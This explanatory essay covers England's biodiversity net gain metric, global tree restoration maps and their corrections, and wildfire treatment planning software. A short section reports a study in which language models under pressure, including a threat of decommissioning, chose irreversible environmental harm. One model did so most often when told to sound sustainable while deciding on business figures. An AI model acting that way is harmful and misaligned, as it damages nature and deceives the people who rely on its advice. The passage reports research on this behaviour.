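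With the first plan, the builder needs 2.1 more units from elsewhere. A farmer who turns wheat into neutral grassland in moderate condition raises each hectare from 2 units to 6.7, a gain of 4.7. The builder needs 0.45 hectares of this if the farm is in the same council area, 0.60 if it is in a neighbouring area, and 0.90 if it is further away.

### Habitat, plants and the baseline

The metric uses habitat as a stand-in for species, so assessors can calculate these scores without counting animals. Plants largely determine both the type of habitat and its condition. Modified grassland, for example, needs at least six plant species per square metre to count as being in moderate condition. Cicely Marshall, a plant scientist at the University of Cambridge, objected that the metric gives all cropland a low score although its ecological value varies greatly with how people farm it. An organic field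 full of insects and a heavily sprayed one both start at 2 units per hectare.

The metric's baseline is the site's biodiversity value just before development, so a builder on intensively farmed land has little to replace. An owner could lower the baseline by clearing the site first. To discourage this, the Act sets the baseline at the land's value before the damage if someone has degraded it without planning permission since 30 January 2020.

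Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024, last updated June 2026) gives woodland extra protection. If a wood has been felled and no evidence of its type and condition remains, the assessor must treat it as woodland of high distinctiveness, with its condition fixed at "good". That comes to 18 units per hectare, nine times the score of wheat, so an owner gains nothing by destroying the evidence along with the trees. But an owner who cleared the land in 2019 keeps the lower baseline.

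### Do the units track wildlife?

Marshall, Wade and colleagues (2024), in *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity*, calculated the metric's units for 24 sites across England and compared these scores with long-term species records from the same sites. Plant biodiversity matched the scores, but bird and butterfly biodiversity did not, according to the University of Cambridge's summary, *No evidence England's new biodiversity boost planning policy will help birds*.

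The match with plants is useful but not very surprising, since assessors use plants to work out the scores. With only 24 sites, a correlation has to be about 0.4 or stronger to be distinguishable from chance, so a weak link with birds or butterflies may exist, but it would be a poor basis for a national market. Jo Treweek, one of the paper's authors, helped develop the framework behind the metric, so the criticism doesn't come only from outsiders.

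The metric does no better with insects. *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity* (Duffus, Atkins and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with the number of invertebrate species, the number of individuals and the mix of species present. The result matters outside England because new biodiversity credit schemes elsewhere are based on the same metric. *Metrics based on habitat area and condition are poor proxies*, a summary from the University of Oxford's Agile Initiative, concludes that site evaluations should consider more than habitat type and condition, and that species surveys should accompany the metric.

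An insect specialist might worry that scoring each patch of habitat captures little of how the patches combine. Many insects need bare ground, flowers and scrub close together, a mix that old industrial land can provide. Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery site in Essex, now has 3,200 species, including the rare shrill carder bee, according to the RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026).

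### The complaint from rewilding

Rewilding projects let grazing animals, floods and natural regrowth shape the land, often without a fixed end point, but the metric requires a landowner to name the future habitat and its condition. In 2021 The Guardian reported ecologists' complaints that an earlier version of the metric undervalued scrub like that at Knepp, a rewilded estate in Sussex known for its nightingales and turtle doves.

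The current values only partly support this. Mixed scrub has the same distinctiveness as neutral grassland, and a hectare of either in good condition scores 12. Bramble scrub has a fixed condition score of 1, so a hectare can never score more than 4. The larger problem comes from the multipliers for newly created habitat. Here is what a hectare of each would score if the developer promised good condition.

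| New habitat | Distinctiveness | Difficulty | Delay | Units per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other neutral grassland | 4 | 1 | 0.700 | 8.40 |
| Mixed scrub | 4 | 1 | 0.700 | 8.40 |
| Modified grassland | 2 | 1 | 0.779 | 4.67 |
| Lowland meadow | 8 | 0.33 | 0.586 | 4.64 |
| Lowland heathland | 6 | 0.33 | 0.320 | 1.90 |

Lowland meadow is in the top band for distinctiveness, yet creating it earns slightly fewer units than creating modified grassland in good condition. Creating heathland earns less than 2 units per hectare, the value of the wheat field it might replace. Wood pasture, the mixture of trees and grazed land that many rewilding projects aim for, has a difficulty multiplier of 0.1, so it earns at most 2.4 units per hectare even before the discount for delay.

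There are good reasons for these low numbers. Attempts to create rare habitats often fail, and the multipliers make it expensive to destroy existing ones. A hectare of good heathland has 18 units, so a developer who built on it would need to create about 9.5 hectares of new heath to replace it. But the same multipliers discourage people from creating heath to sell as units. Defra would need to replace the single number for difficulty with separate numbers to deter destruction without also deterring restoration.

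Defra's Rule 4 lets a council accept a departure from the normal method for complex changes such as new heathland, for restoring a river's bends, or for large-scale restoration of natural processes. The June 2026 guide added examples. The site must have optimal conditions and the team must have a "negligible risk of failure", which is hard to promise for a project meant to leave the outcome open.

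Defra largely agrees with the critics about the metric's wider limits. In its guide, it describes units as a proxy with only relative value, and says the metric is no substitute for expert advice. Existing legal protection for species still applies. These points are a fair reply to anyone who treats units as a full description of a site. They are less convincing as a defence of the 10 percent rule, because whether a developer has met it depends on units alone, whatever an expert advises about bees.

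### Less habitat, of a higher promised quality

Some councils required biodiversity net gain before it became law. Zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues collected the assessments for developments in six of these councils for *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain* (2021). Under the plans, biodiversity units would rise by 20 percent in total, while the area of non-urban habitat would fall by 34 percent. Developers mostly made up for the lost land by promising smaller areas of better habitat that would be delivered years later. About 95 percent of the units were to come from land within or next to the development.

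This is the three-hectare example on a larger scale. Wildlife didn't necessarily lose out, since a small flowery meadow can hold more species than a large field of wheat. But the developments traded a certain loss of area for a forecast improvement in quality. Defra acknowledges in its guide that the metric sets no minimum ratio between the area lost and the area replaced. It recommends that developers aim to maintain the extent of habitat, and warns that compensating for lost woodland only by improving other woods will shrink the total area of woodland. Following this advice is optional and doesn't affect the score.

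### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes unreliable when people use it as a target. For example, students who are graded on a vocabulary list learn the list, and their marks no longer show how many words they know.

Goodhart's law predicts that biodiversity units will become a worse guide to nature once developers need them. The poor match between units and butterflies is not an example of this, because the match was poor to begin with. A direct test would compare scores and species on sites finished under the 2024 rules. There is only indirect evidence so far, because most of the promised habitats are still years from their target condition.

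Developers normally hire the ecologist who scores a site's condition, and they benefit from a low score before building and a high one afterwards. In the three-hectare example, the choice between "moderate" and "good" was worth 1.7 units. Defra limits the room for judgement by requiring evidence for each score and letting assessors move at most one step from the result on the standard form. Surveyors can also differ without any intent to favour the developer. In a test of an older habitat-mapping method, Cherrill and McClean (1999) found that pairs of professional ecologists agreed on only a quarter of the land on average. This is a reason to expect condition scores to vary too, which makes it easy to shift them in the developer's favour, although it is not evidence that assessors do so.

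There is firmer evidence that promises go unfulfilled. For *Lost Nature* (2024), a report for the campaign group Wild Justice, Kiera Chapman, Malcolm Tait and a colleague at the University of Sheffield visited 42 new housing developments in five council areas. They found only 53 percent of the ecological features developers had promised, or 34 percent excluding newly planted trees. These estates predate the national requirement, so the study measures the habits of house builders and councils rather than the effect of the metric. I still think it is the most worrying result, because the same builders and councils now have to deliver the biodiversity units.

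A missing hedge is a breach of the rules, whereas Goodhart's law is about people who follow them. The two problems are connected because the developer earns the units when the council approves the plan. The metric therefore rewards a good forecast, and whether the hedge is planted and survives depends on enforcement. Rampling, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving biodiversity net gain by addressing governance gaps*, estimated that 27 percent of the units in their sample were at risk because nobody had a reliable way to make developers deliver them on site. Off-site gains are somewhat safer, since the landowner must sign a legal agreement and enter the land in a public register.

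People can also avoid a target by claiming an exemption from it. The "de minimis" exemption covers projects that affect less than 25 square metres of ordinary habitat and less than 5 metres of hedgerow or similar features. The RSPB, Britain's largest bird charity, reports that about 86 percent of planning applications claimed an exemption in the first year and that this one accounted for more than half of all cases. It says developers widely abuse the rule, which lets them declare the value of their own sites. Many applications really are for tiny jobs, so a high exemption rate doesn't prove abuse, but self-declaration makes abuse hard to detect.

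### Automated scoring

The official spreadsheet already automates part of the scoring. Once an assessor enters the habitat and its target condition, the spreadsheet fills in the distinctiveness, difficulty and delay. Mistakes in the spreadsheet affect every user. *Statutory biodiversity metric tools and guides version history* records that one release corrected the difficulty multipliers for ordinary ponds and other habitats.

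The version for small sites also fills in the condition, setting most habitats to moderate before development. A hectare of neutral grassland in good condition should score 12 but gets 8, so the builder has a third less to replace. A hectare in poor condition also gets 8 when it should score 4. These errors might cancel out across the country but not on any one site, and owners of good grassland have the most to gain from using the simple version.

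Commercial products are meant to replace more of the fieldwork. AiDash, an American company, sells software that estimates units from satellite images. Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, combines satellite images, field records and machine learning to make a national map of broad habitats called Living England. Such maps are good for a first look at a large area, but the metric requires finer distinctions. For example, mistaking modified grassland for neutral grassland doubles the score. A satellite also can't count the plant species in a square metre of turf. Defra still requires a professional survey to determine the habitat type.

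Companies that advertise the accuracy of such a tool usually mean how closely it agrees with a surveyor's map. Even a tool that agreed perfectly would only reproduce the surveyor's score, and independent tests by Marshall and colleagues and by Duffus and colleagues suggest that this score misses much of the animal life. Faster scoring would make the units cheaper, but it would not make them a better guide to birds or insects.

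Software can also arrange a site to earn as many units as possible. Given a spare hectare and the values in the table of new habitats, it would choose neutral grassland or mixed scrub and always set the target condition to good. It would never choose heathland unless a trading rule required it. A more realistic objective for a builder, much like Marxan's, is to reach the 10 percent gain at the lowest cost. Exceeding 10 percent is then worthwhile only if someone will buy the surplus units. A developer could do this with a calculator, but a program can try thousands of layouts and will find whatever the formula overvalues.

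### Which sites still count

Since late 2025, the government has mostly changed which sites the formula applies to rather than the formula itself. On 16 December 2025 the Housing Secretary announced an exemption for developments of up to 0.2 hectares (Mondaq, *Biodiversity net gain for minor, medium and brownfield development and NSIPs*), which the government confirmed in April 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) notes that small developers made many of the complaints about the small-sites tool, and that Defra now plans to replace the metric's spreadsheet with a web-based tool.

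The new rules took effect on 6 August 2026. Defra's *Biodiversity net gain amendments and transitional arrangements published* (2026) lists the other changes:

- Temporary developments are exempt if the land will be restored within five years, unless they harm priority habitat on the site.
- People who build their own homes no longer have a separate exemption.
- Small developments that still have to comply can go straight to off-site habitat, without first trying to improve their own land.

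That last change takes nature away from the people who live beside the new buildings. It may also move some biodiversity gains from unmonitored verges to registered land, so it could help wildlife more than its critics expect.

The exemption for small sites is harder to defend on ecological grounds. Bristol Tree Forum's *Small sites, big losses* (2026) examined 505 gain plans and 320 metric calculations from 59 planning authorities, and found that the exemption removes roughly half of all development sites from the scheme. The forum campaigns for trees, and those sites cover much less than half of the land, but Burges Salmon also reports that more than half of the smallest applications now delivering net gain are expected to drop out.

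In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government announced a larger exemption, for housing on sites of up to 1.5 hectares of brownfield land, meaning land that people have built on before. According to Gowling WLG's *Biodiversity net gain three key policy updates*, the government had argued in its consultation that net gain on such land can be more complex and proportionately more expensive. The RSPB objects that the exemption ignores how much wildlife a site has. The metric puts the flower-rich mosaic found on some old industrial land in the high band, so 1.5 hectares of it in good condition has 27 units. A builder could clear it without having to deliver any net gain, but would still have to deliver the full 10 percent on 1.5 hectares of wheat, which has 3 units.

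The harm also falls unevenly on people. In *Biodiversity Net Gain*, Hayns (2026), writing as head of the professional body for ecologists, warned of green spaces for the wealthy and "biodiversity deserts for the poor". Small and brownfield sites are more common in deprived places, and the RSPB says that more than four in five applications there could now fall outside the scheme.

Stone's *Biodiversity Net Gain* reports that in April the government said it would bring major infrastructure projects, such as large wind and solar farms, into the scheme later in 2026. Defra's *Biodiversity net gain* (2026) has guidance for developers of these projects, updated on 3 November.

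The 10 percent figure is also in dispute. National planning policy published in August 2026 told councils not to demand more in their local plans, and to give no weight to higher figures when deciding applications. A rewilding charity threatened legal action the following month. The Lifescape Project's *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government*, dated 12 November, reports that ministers have since confirmed that councils keep their legal power to seek more than 10 percent.

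## Maps of where trees could be restored

England's metric compares a building site with its own condition shortly before work starts. That kind of baseline can't show how much forest a continent has lost. Most countries have no record of their tree cover before people began clearing it, but researchers can estimate it with machine learning. *The global tree restoration potential*, by Bastin, Finegold and colleagues, did this for the whole world in July 2019. Its map became one of the most influential and most disputed modelled baselines in conservation.

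### How a model produces a baseline

The training data came from protected areas, where people have changed the vegetation less than elsewhere. Analysts examined images of 78,774 plots in these areas and recorded how much of the ground tree crowns covered. Bastin and colleagues then matched each plot with ten sets of data on its soil and climate.

The researchers used a random forest, a common machine-learning method. It builds many flowcharts, each of which sorts the plots with a series of questions, such as whether yearly rainfall is above a certain level, until the plots in each group have similar tree cover. To predict the tree cover of a new place, the program runs data about that place through every flowchart and averages the results. When the researchers tested the model on plots they had not used to build it, it explained about 71 percent of the variation in tree cover.

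They then applied the model to all land, in squares about a kilometre across, to predict the tree cover each square could have under today's climate with little human activity. The gap is this baseline prediction minus the current tree cover. If the model predicts 40 percent tree cover for a square kilometre that has 15 percent now, the gap is 25 percentage points, or 25 hectares of canopy. Gaps on farmland and in towns count as zero.

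The model predicted 4.4 billion hectares of canopy worldwide. About 2.8 billion exist already, and some 0.7 billion of the rest would fall on farms and cities, leaving 0.9 billion hectares of "restoration potential". The researchers multiplied this by the average carbon stored in each type of ecosystem and estimated that the trees would hold 205 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon once mature. People have added about 300 gigatonnes to the atmosphere, so the study became known for the idea that trees could remove two-thirds of it. Later studies have superseded both headline figures by changing what they count and how.

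The 0.9 billion hectare figure refers to canopy area, so a hectare where trees could cover another 50 percent of the ground counts as half a hectare. The land involved is roughly twice the canopy figure, at 1.7 or 1.8 billion hectares.

Predicting how many trees a climate allows is a scientific task. When a place has fewer trees than predicted, calling the shortfall "restoration potential" adds a judgement that the place has been damaged and that more trees would repair it. Few people would dispute that judgement for a cleared rainforest.

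### Fire, grazing and the savannas

It is hard to map where trees could be restored in savannas and grasslands. *Comment on "The global tree restoration potential"* (Veldman, Aleman and colleagues, 2019) explains that where yearly rainfall is between 500 and 2,500 mm, climate alone cannot predict tree cover, because fire and large grazing animals also affect it. A place that burns every few years can stay grassy while another with the same rain and soil rarely burns and grows into forest.

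None of the model's ten datasets covered fire or grazing, so it cannot distinguish a wooded place from one that fire or grazing keeps grassy when the two are otherwise alike. It predicts an intermediate tree cover for both, which makes the grassy one appear short of trees. Subtracting existing tree cover from the prediction then counts trees that are absent because of fire or antelopes the same way as trees that people cut down, although nobody wrote a rule that fire is damage.

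Veldman and colleagues point out that savannas and grasslands are millions of years older than humans, and that lightning started fires in them before people did. Restoring one usually means cutting down trees and burning the grass. Yet the map showed opportunities for trees in Yellowstone National Park, a mosaic of forest and grassland that people have protected since the nineteenth century. In the western Llanos, a huge savanna in Colombia, it showed a potential tree cover of 75 to 100 percent. Veldman and colleagues suspect that the model had no nearby savanna to train on because the nearest protected areas were in rainforest.

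Bastin and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote in the original paper that some protected areas may have unnaturally high tree cover because fires are rare there, and that restoration must not destroy native grasslands. They measured tree cover on a continuous scale, so that a lightly wooded savanna could be its own baseline. But their warning about grasslands did not reduce the total area they reported. After correcting an error about soil, Veldman and colleagues found that 46 percent of the remaining carbon came from adding trees to grasslands, savannas and shrublands.

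### The carbon estimate and its correction

The largest error concerned soil carbon. According to Veldman and colleagues, the estimate assumed that land without trees has no carbon in its soil, so it counted carbon already in the soil as a gain from new trees. In humid tropical savannas, 86 percent of the carbon is already underground. Correcting this error reduced the 205-gigatonne estimate by about 98 gigatonnes.

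A further 17 gigatonnes came from far northern and mountain regions. Trees there are darker than the snow or grass they replace, so they absorb more sunlight, and the extra heat can outweigh the cooling from the carbon they store. Excluding those regions and the grassy ones left about 42 gigatonnes, a fifth of the original figure.

Other critics disputed different parts of the claim. Skidmore, Wang and colleagues (2019) reinterpreted the same data and concluded that absorbing human emissions would take at least three times as much land. Another group, led by the climate scientist Pierre Friedlingstein, called the headline claim "simply incorrect scientifically and dangerously misleading" (quoted in REDD-Monitor, 2019).

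Bastin and colleagues first replied that their "original estimations are accurate", according to Sterman and Kapmeier (2020), in *Can trees solve the climate crisis?* Seven months later, their *Erratum for the Report*, dated 29 May 2020, identified three areas that needed clarification or correction. The first was the statement that tree restoration is the most effective solution to climate change, which the researchers now called incorrect, according to Legal Planet's *Trees Will Not Solve Climate Change* (2020). The abstract's description of restoration changed from "our most effective climate change solution to date", in the original reproduced by TABLE, to "one of the most effective carbon drawdown solutions".

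The corrected paper keeps the figures of 0.9 billion hectares and 205 gigatonnes, but notes that only about 45 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air. Oceans and plants absorb the rest, and would release some of it if the level in the air fell. If the same percentage applies in reverse, storing 205 gigatonnes in trees would lower the amount in the air by about 92 gigatonnes, less than a third of the 300 that people have added.

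Trees also take a long time to mature. Sterman and Kapmeier simulated the climate effect of planting 900 million hectares of trees, starting in 2020. By 2100, the trees had absorbed 348 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide (about 95 gigatonnes of carbon), and the world was only a tenth of a degree cooler than without them.

### From the map to planting campaigns

The map reached the public much faster than the corrections did. Scientific American's *Massive Forest Restoration Could Greatly Slow Global Warming* (2019) reported that, alongside the paper, the team was opening an online planning tool that let anyone zoom in on a place to see where new forest could start. Plant-for-the-Planet, a charity that runs a campaign to plant a trillion trees, helped fund the study. In *Addressing critiques refines global estimates of reforestation potential for climate change mitigation*, Fesenmyer, Poor and colleagues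 (2025) credit the map with launching the Trillion Trees movement and say that the UN's climate panel used another of the disputed maps to set the maximum that reforestation could contribute to climate mitigation.

Planning platforms have since made this kind of analysis routine. UN Biodiversity Lab's *WePlan-Forests* (2025) describes a free tool of the same name for tropical and subtropical countries. Officials can use it without training in mapping or conservation planning to find where restoring forest would do most for climate and biodiversity, taking account of the cost. The tool compares possible sites for forest with each other, so an official who starts with it has already chosen to restore forest rather than grassland.

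Under the Bonn Challenge, countries aim to restore 350 million hectares of deforested or degraded land by 2030 (Catanoso, *There's far less land available for reforestation than we think, study finds*). Bastin and colleagues' map is generous, yet when they compared it with the pledges of 48 countries, about a tenth of the countries had promised far more land than it showed as available. Parr, te Beest and Stevens (2024), in *Conflation of reforestation with restoration is widespread*, found that in Africa, governments had set aside an area of savanna and other non-forest land about the size of France for forest restoration.

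Fesenmyer and colleagues put national forest pledges at 327 million hectares, but found only 106 million hectares suitable for new forest in the countries that made them. Governments can also count trees on farms or better care of existing forests toward their pledges, so the remaining 221 million hectares need not all be grassland. But officials who have to report hectares will find open land the easiest place to plant.

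Paul Smith, who heads Botanic Gardens Conservation International, told Mongabay that several projects had failed his organization's biodiversity assessment because they planted native trees in grassland and displaced the species living there.

### Other objectives, other maps

Fesenmyer and colleagues, with Veldman as a co-author, set out to answer the critics. They began with places where both Bastin's map and a newer one predicted dense forest with little uncertainty, then removed land in stages. They defined dense forest as at least 60 percent tree cover, whereas Bastin and colleagues had used 10 percent.

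| Filter | Million hectares left |
|---|---|
| Both maps predict dense forest | 2,393 |
| Remove land that burned at least twice between 2002 and 2022 | 2,242 |
| Remove existing forest, water, bare ground and permanent ice | 305 |
| Remove cropland, towns, wetlands, peat and places where trees would warm the climate | 195 |

About 98 million people live on those 195 million hectares. Limiting the map to countries where citizens can influence decisions leaves 121 million hectares, and limiting it to protected areas leaves 6 million. Only half a million hectares meet every condition the researchers tried.

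In some forests, frequent fires are a form of damage, for example where invasive grasses have made the land more flammable. Fesenmyer and colleagues acknowledge that their fire filter excludes such places, even though controlling the fires there might bring the forest back. Satellites can record how often a place burns, but judging whether it should burn that often requires someone who knows its history.

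illuminem reports a different set of exclusions by Wang and colleagues (2025), who removed land where trees would threaten biodiversity, use scarce water or warm the climate. They were left with 389 million hectares, twice as much.

Tölgyesi, Csikós and colleagues (2025), in *Limited carbon sequestration potential from global ecosystem restoration*, changed the objective more fundamentally. Their model also predicted natural vegetation from climate, soil and terrain, but it estimated the share of forest, shrubland, grassland and wetland in each place, so a savanna could count as grassland rather than as land missing its forest. (A 2020 map of global restoration priorities, covered in a later section, had also included all four vegetation types.) They found 2,876 million hectares available for restoration, of which about 40 percent was forest and a third was grassland.

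They also counted the carbon differently, by adding up what each ecosystem would absorb per year until 2100 and subtracting what the present vegetation absorbs. If all the restoration started at once, the total would be 136 gigatonnes. With a fifth of it under way by 2030 and the rest spread over the century, the total would be 85 gigatonnes, or 97 gigatonnes if the early work went to the places that store the most carbon. Climate change may turn some forests into savanna or shrubland, and when the researchers included such shifts, the gain fell to almost nothing.

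The 97 gigatonnes covers only carbon that plants and soil remove from the air. It excludes the emissions that rewetting drained peatland could prevent, so it understates the climate benefit of restoring wetlands.

Tölgyesi concludes that planners should stop choosing sites mainly for carbon. A forest on the slope above a village may store less carbon than one elsewhere but protect the village from flash floods. If the objective is flood protection, the best place to plant depends on where people live.

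Wijenayake and colleagues (2026) modelled the habitat of 8,428 plant and vertebrate species under present and future climates, and compared how new forest would affect those species with how much carbon it would store. Moist tropical forest regions had the most places where new forest would benefit both species and carbon storage. In temperate grasslands, new forest would store a moderate amount of carbon, but the existing species were especially vulnerable. Results also varied a lot within regions. In subtropical dry forest, 38 percent of the land suited forest species fairly well, but planting elsewhere in that zone would put wildlife at risk. The study is too coarse for choosing sites, and it assumes that projects plant native trees, but many projects don't.

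### Facts and values in the figures

| Estimate | What counts | Area (million hectares) | Carbon (gigatonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastin and colleagues | Any extra canopy that climate and soil allow outside farms and towns | 900 of canopy, on about 1,750 of land | 205 at maturity |
| Veldman and colleagues | The same, with soil corrected, minus grassy, far northern and mountain regions | – | 42 at maturity |
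| Fesenmyer and colleagues, main map | New dense forest, with safeguards | 195 | 18 in 30 years |
| The same, protected areas only | New dense forest in parks and reserves | 6 | 0.4 in 30 years |
| The same, looser definition | Open woodland as well | 845 to 1,135 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | New forest that avoids harm to wildlife, water and climate | 389 | – |
| Tölgyesi and colleagues | Forest, shrubland, grassland and wetland | 2,876 | 97 by 2100 |

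The table's figure for Fesenmyer and colleagues is their yearly rate multiplied by 30 and converted from carbon dioxide to carbon. Their 195 million hectares should be compared with Bastin's 1,750 million, since both measure land, and is about 89 percent lower.

Several of these differences are factual. Soil under grass already holds carbon, and failing to count it explains 98 of the 163 gigatonnes that Veldman and colleagues removed. Whether trees warm or cool a snowy region and how fast a forest grows are also factual questions. But the choice between counting carbon in 2100 and counting it once the trees have matured depends on how much people care about the more distant future.

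The definition of forest changed the total area on Fesenmyer and colleagues' map more than any of the alternative data they tested. When they tried other data on existing forest or cropland, the total rose by less than 7 percent. When they lowered the threshold from 60 to 30 percent tree cover and relaxed a related limit on plant mass, the total more than quadrupled, to 845 million hectares. Also including frequently burned land raised it to 1,135 million. They chose the 60 percent threshold largely to keep trees off savannas and protect what lives there, and no measurement could show that it is the right one.

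The dispute over grasslands is partly about facts and partly about values. Savannas are ancient ecosystems, and it is wrong to call them degraded forest. Someone who accepts this could still want trees planted on them because they value storing carbon more than protecting grassland plants and animals. Even then, they should want a map that includes soil carbon and fire, since trees planted in a savanna may burn.

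### Restoration advice from language models

People can now ask a chatbot how to restore a piece of land without looking at any map. The main published test, from 2024, is already dated. CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise* describes how Danilo Urzedo and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked ChatGPT 30 questions about ecological restoration, 1,000 times each.

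ChatGPT defaulted to trees, which made up almost 92 percent of its mentions of plant types, and 69 percent of the techniques it described involved planting or reforestation. It said little about grasslands, savannas, drylands or coasts, and usually predicted good results. More than two-thirds of its answers relied on the expertise of male academics at American universities, while 7 percent used evidence from low-income and lower-middle-income countries and 2 percent used the experience of Indigenous peoples and local communities. Many of the official restoration pledges come from developing countries, so the advice drew little on evidence from places where much of the work is planned.

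In a separate test in mid-2023, 73 percent of the experts that GPT-3.5 recommended were in the United States. The newer GPT-4 did only somewhat better, at 57 percent. OpenAI has replaced both models several times since, and it is unclear whether its current models still favour trees.

In a commentary summarized in the Salata Institute's *To restore a forest, know when to step back* (2026), Pedro Brancalion and Marcelo Medeiros warn that AI may reinforce the belief that planting is always better than letting a forest regrow, and may encourage planting where forest doesn't naturally occur. They think AI can help identify land that would recover without planting, but that people should set the goals.

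*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026), a more recent experiment on ecological decisions in general, tested whether language models stick to environmentally sound choices under pressure. Models usually protect nature in simple dilemmas. The experiment added pressure in six steps, which included telling the model to treat one metric as its sole objective, threatening to decommission it and telling it to ignore side effects. Qwen3, an openly available model, chose irreversible harm in about a quarter of the relevant cases on average, and in 64 to 77 percent of the most extreme ones. When the instructions also told it to speak warmly about sustainability but base its decisions on the business figures, the average rose to 97 percent.

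The best of the 21 current models that Northen and Wang compared almost never gave in to pressure, so the leading chatbots may be much harder to push into an openly destructive choice. Planting trees on a savanna is a different kind of error because it looks environmentally friendly. A model could do well on a test like this and still recommend it, particularly to someone who asks only for the most carbon per hectare.

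## Planning forest thinning and burning in the western United States

Managers of the dry pine and mixed-conifer forests of the western United States more often want fewer trees, whereas the tree restoration maps identified places with too few. The usual explanation is that agencies put out nearly every fire for a century while loggers took the biggest trees. Small trees crowded in and dead wood built up, so fires that would once have stayed near the ground now climb into the canopy and kill whole stands (patches of fairly uniform forest). A minority of scientists reject much of this account, which matters for planning software because some of it uses past forest conditions as a baseline.

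Managers can thin a forest by cutting some of the trees, usually the smaller ones, or burn it deliberately in mild weather, which is called prescribed burning. They often do both. Crews and money are limited, so agencies use planning tools to decide which stands to treat first.

### How the tools score a stand

Most American fire-risk tools simulate many fires to estimate the chance that each patch of ground will burn at each level of intensity, usually measured by flame length. Experts then draw up a response function for each thing people value, such as houses, a reservoir or a rare bird's habitat. The function shows how much of its value the thing would lose or gain at each intensity. Houses lose value in any fire, but a plant that needs open ground may gain from short flames and lose only from long ones.

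If pᵢ is the chance of a fire of intensity i, and rᵢⱼ is the response of thing j to that fire, the expected change in the value of everything on the patch is

Σⱼ wⱼ Σᵢ pᵢrᵢⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight on thing j. The weights come from people, often in a workshop of agency leaders or local partners.

Participants normally give points to a whole category, and the tool spreads those points over the area the category covers. Suppose they give 80 points to homes, which cover 4,000 hectares, and 40 points to owl habitat, which covers 1,000. Each hectare of homes then counts for 0.02 points and each hectare of owl habitat for 0.04. If a biologist redraws the map so that owl habitat covers 4,000 hectares, each hectare of habitat drops to 0.01 points, even though the participants value owl habitat as much as before.

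*A collaborative, cloud-based decision support system for structured wildfire risk mitigation planning* (Safford, Miller and colleagues, December 2025) describes the Vibrant Planet Platform, a commercial system built on this method. All the paper's authors work or have worked for Vibrant Planet, the California company that sells the platform, and some own stock in the company.

The platform divides a landscape into units of 3 or 4 hectares, using a machine-learning model that estimates the height and cover of trees from aerial images. Users set weights for eight objectives, including safety, biodiversity, water and recreation. For each unit, the software scores every feasible treatment by adding the fire damage it would avoid to its direct effects, such as the changes thinning makes to a habitat even if there is no fire. Response functions rate the effects of both fires and treatments from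 −1 to 1. The software picks the highest-scoring treatment for each unit and passes the scores to an optimizer.

The optimizer is ForSys, a program the US Forest Service developed. It groups stands into projects that serve the chosen objectives within limits such as a budget. USDA Forest Service's *Prioritizing restoration and risk reduction landscape projects with the ForSys planning system* reports more than 25 published case studies in five countries. The agency also used ForSys to choose where to start its national effort against wildfire.

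Vibrant Planet's version of ForSys uses a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the best remaining option. This is fast but can miss the best combination. With a budget of 10, a greedy planner would pick a project that costs 6 and scores 60, because it scores the most per unit of money. The remaining 4 wouldn't cover either of two other projects that cost 5 and score 45 each, which together would have scored 90. The loss seems to be small in practice, because Safford and colleagues report more than 95 percent agreement between ForSys and an exact method.

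Planscape, a free alternative, also uses ForSys. Google's charitable arm and the California Natural Resources Agency launched it in 2022, and the USDA Forest Service's *Planscape* page (updated June 2026) says people have used it on more than 300 projects in California. In one example on that page, Planscape ranks project areas by the probability of severe fire, and users can then check secondary objectives such as the exposure of buildings. These secondary objectives have less influence than the one used in the ranking, because the software has already chosen the candidate areas without them. Simulations of how treatments would alter later fires are planned but not yet available.

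### Homes, owls and two stands

In a hypothetical example, two stands of equal size cost the same to thin. Stand X is beside a village, and stand Y is owl habitat. Thinning does not change the total chance of fire, but it makes a severe fire less likely.

| Stand | Chance of low-intensity fire in 20 years | Chance of high-intensity fire in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| X, unthinned | 10% | 20% |
| X, thinned | 25% | 5% |
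| Y, unthinned | 5% | 35% |
| Y, thinned | 30% | 10% |

On a scale from −100 to 100, the experts score homes at −40 in a low-intensity fire and −100 in a high-intensity one. They score owl habitat at +10 in a low-intensity fire and −80 in a high-intensity one. They also think thinning does 10 points of immediate harm to owl habitat by opening the canopy.

Without thinning, the expected change for the homes is 0.10 × (−40) + 0.20 × (−100) = −24. With thinning it is −15, so the treatment is worth 9 points. The same calculation for the owls gives −27.5 without thinning and −5 with it, a gain of 22.5. After subtracting the 10 points of immediate harm, thinning stand Y is worth 12.5 points.

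If homes and owls each have a weight of 0.5, Y scores 6.25 and X scores 4.5, so the crew goes to the owl habitat first. If homes have a weight of 0.7 and owls 0.3, X scores 6.3 and Y scores 3.75, and the crew starts beside the village. The order changes when the weight on homes passes about 0.58.

A change in how much thinning harms owl habitat can have the same effect as a change in the weights. If the harm is 20 points instead of 10, stand Y is worth only 2.5 points, and the village comes first whenever the weight on homes is above about 0.22.

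### Using the platform with 40 partners

In Colorado and western Kansas, more than 40 local organizations helped the Pike-San Isabel National Forests adapt the Vibrant Planet Platform to about 800,000 hectares. They agreed on 39 things to value, from critical buildings to the habitat of the Mexican spotted owl, and experts worked out the response functions. Three regional groups then set their own priorities and chose about 240,000 hectares to treat. The platform predicted that treating 29 percent of the landscape would cut wildfire hazard across all of it by 42 percent.

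That prediction assumes that thinning makes fires less intense but doesn't change the chance of burning, because the platform doesn't yet simulate how thinning one place affects the chance that fire reaches another. The evidence for its fire maps is stronger. In a test on California's fires from 2020 to 2023, up to 80 percent of the burned area fell within the fifth of the land that similar maps rated most likely to burn.

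Professional foresters agreed with about 85 percent of the platform's judgments about which treatments were feasible in a given place, but often with fewer than half of its choices of the best treatment. Safford and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to small-scale variation in the forest and to social factors, such as how visible the work would be. A forester who rejects the top-scoring treatment because hikers would see the stumps is applying an objective that is not in the formula.

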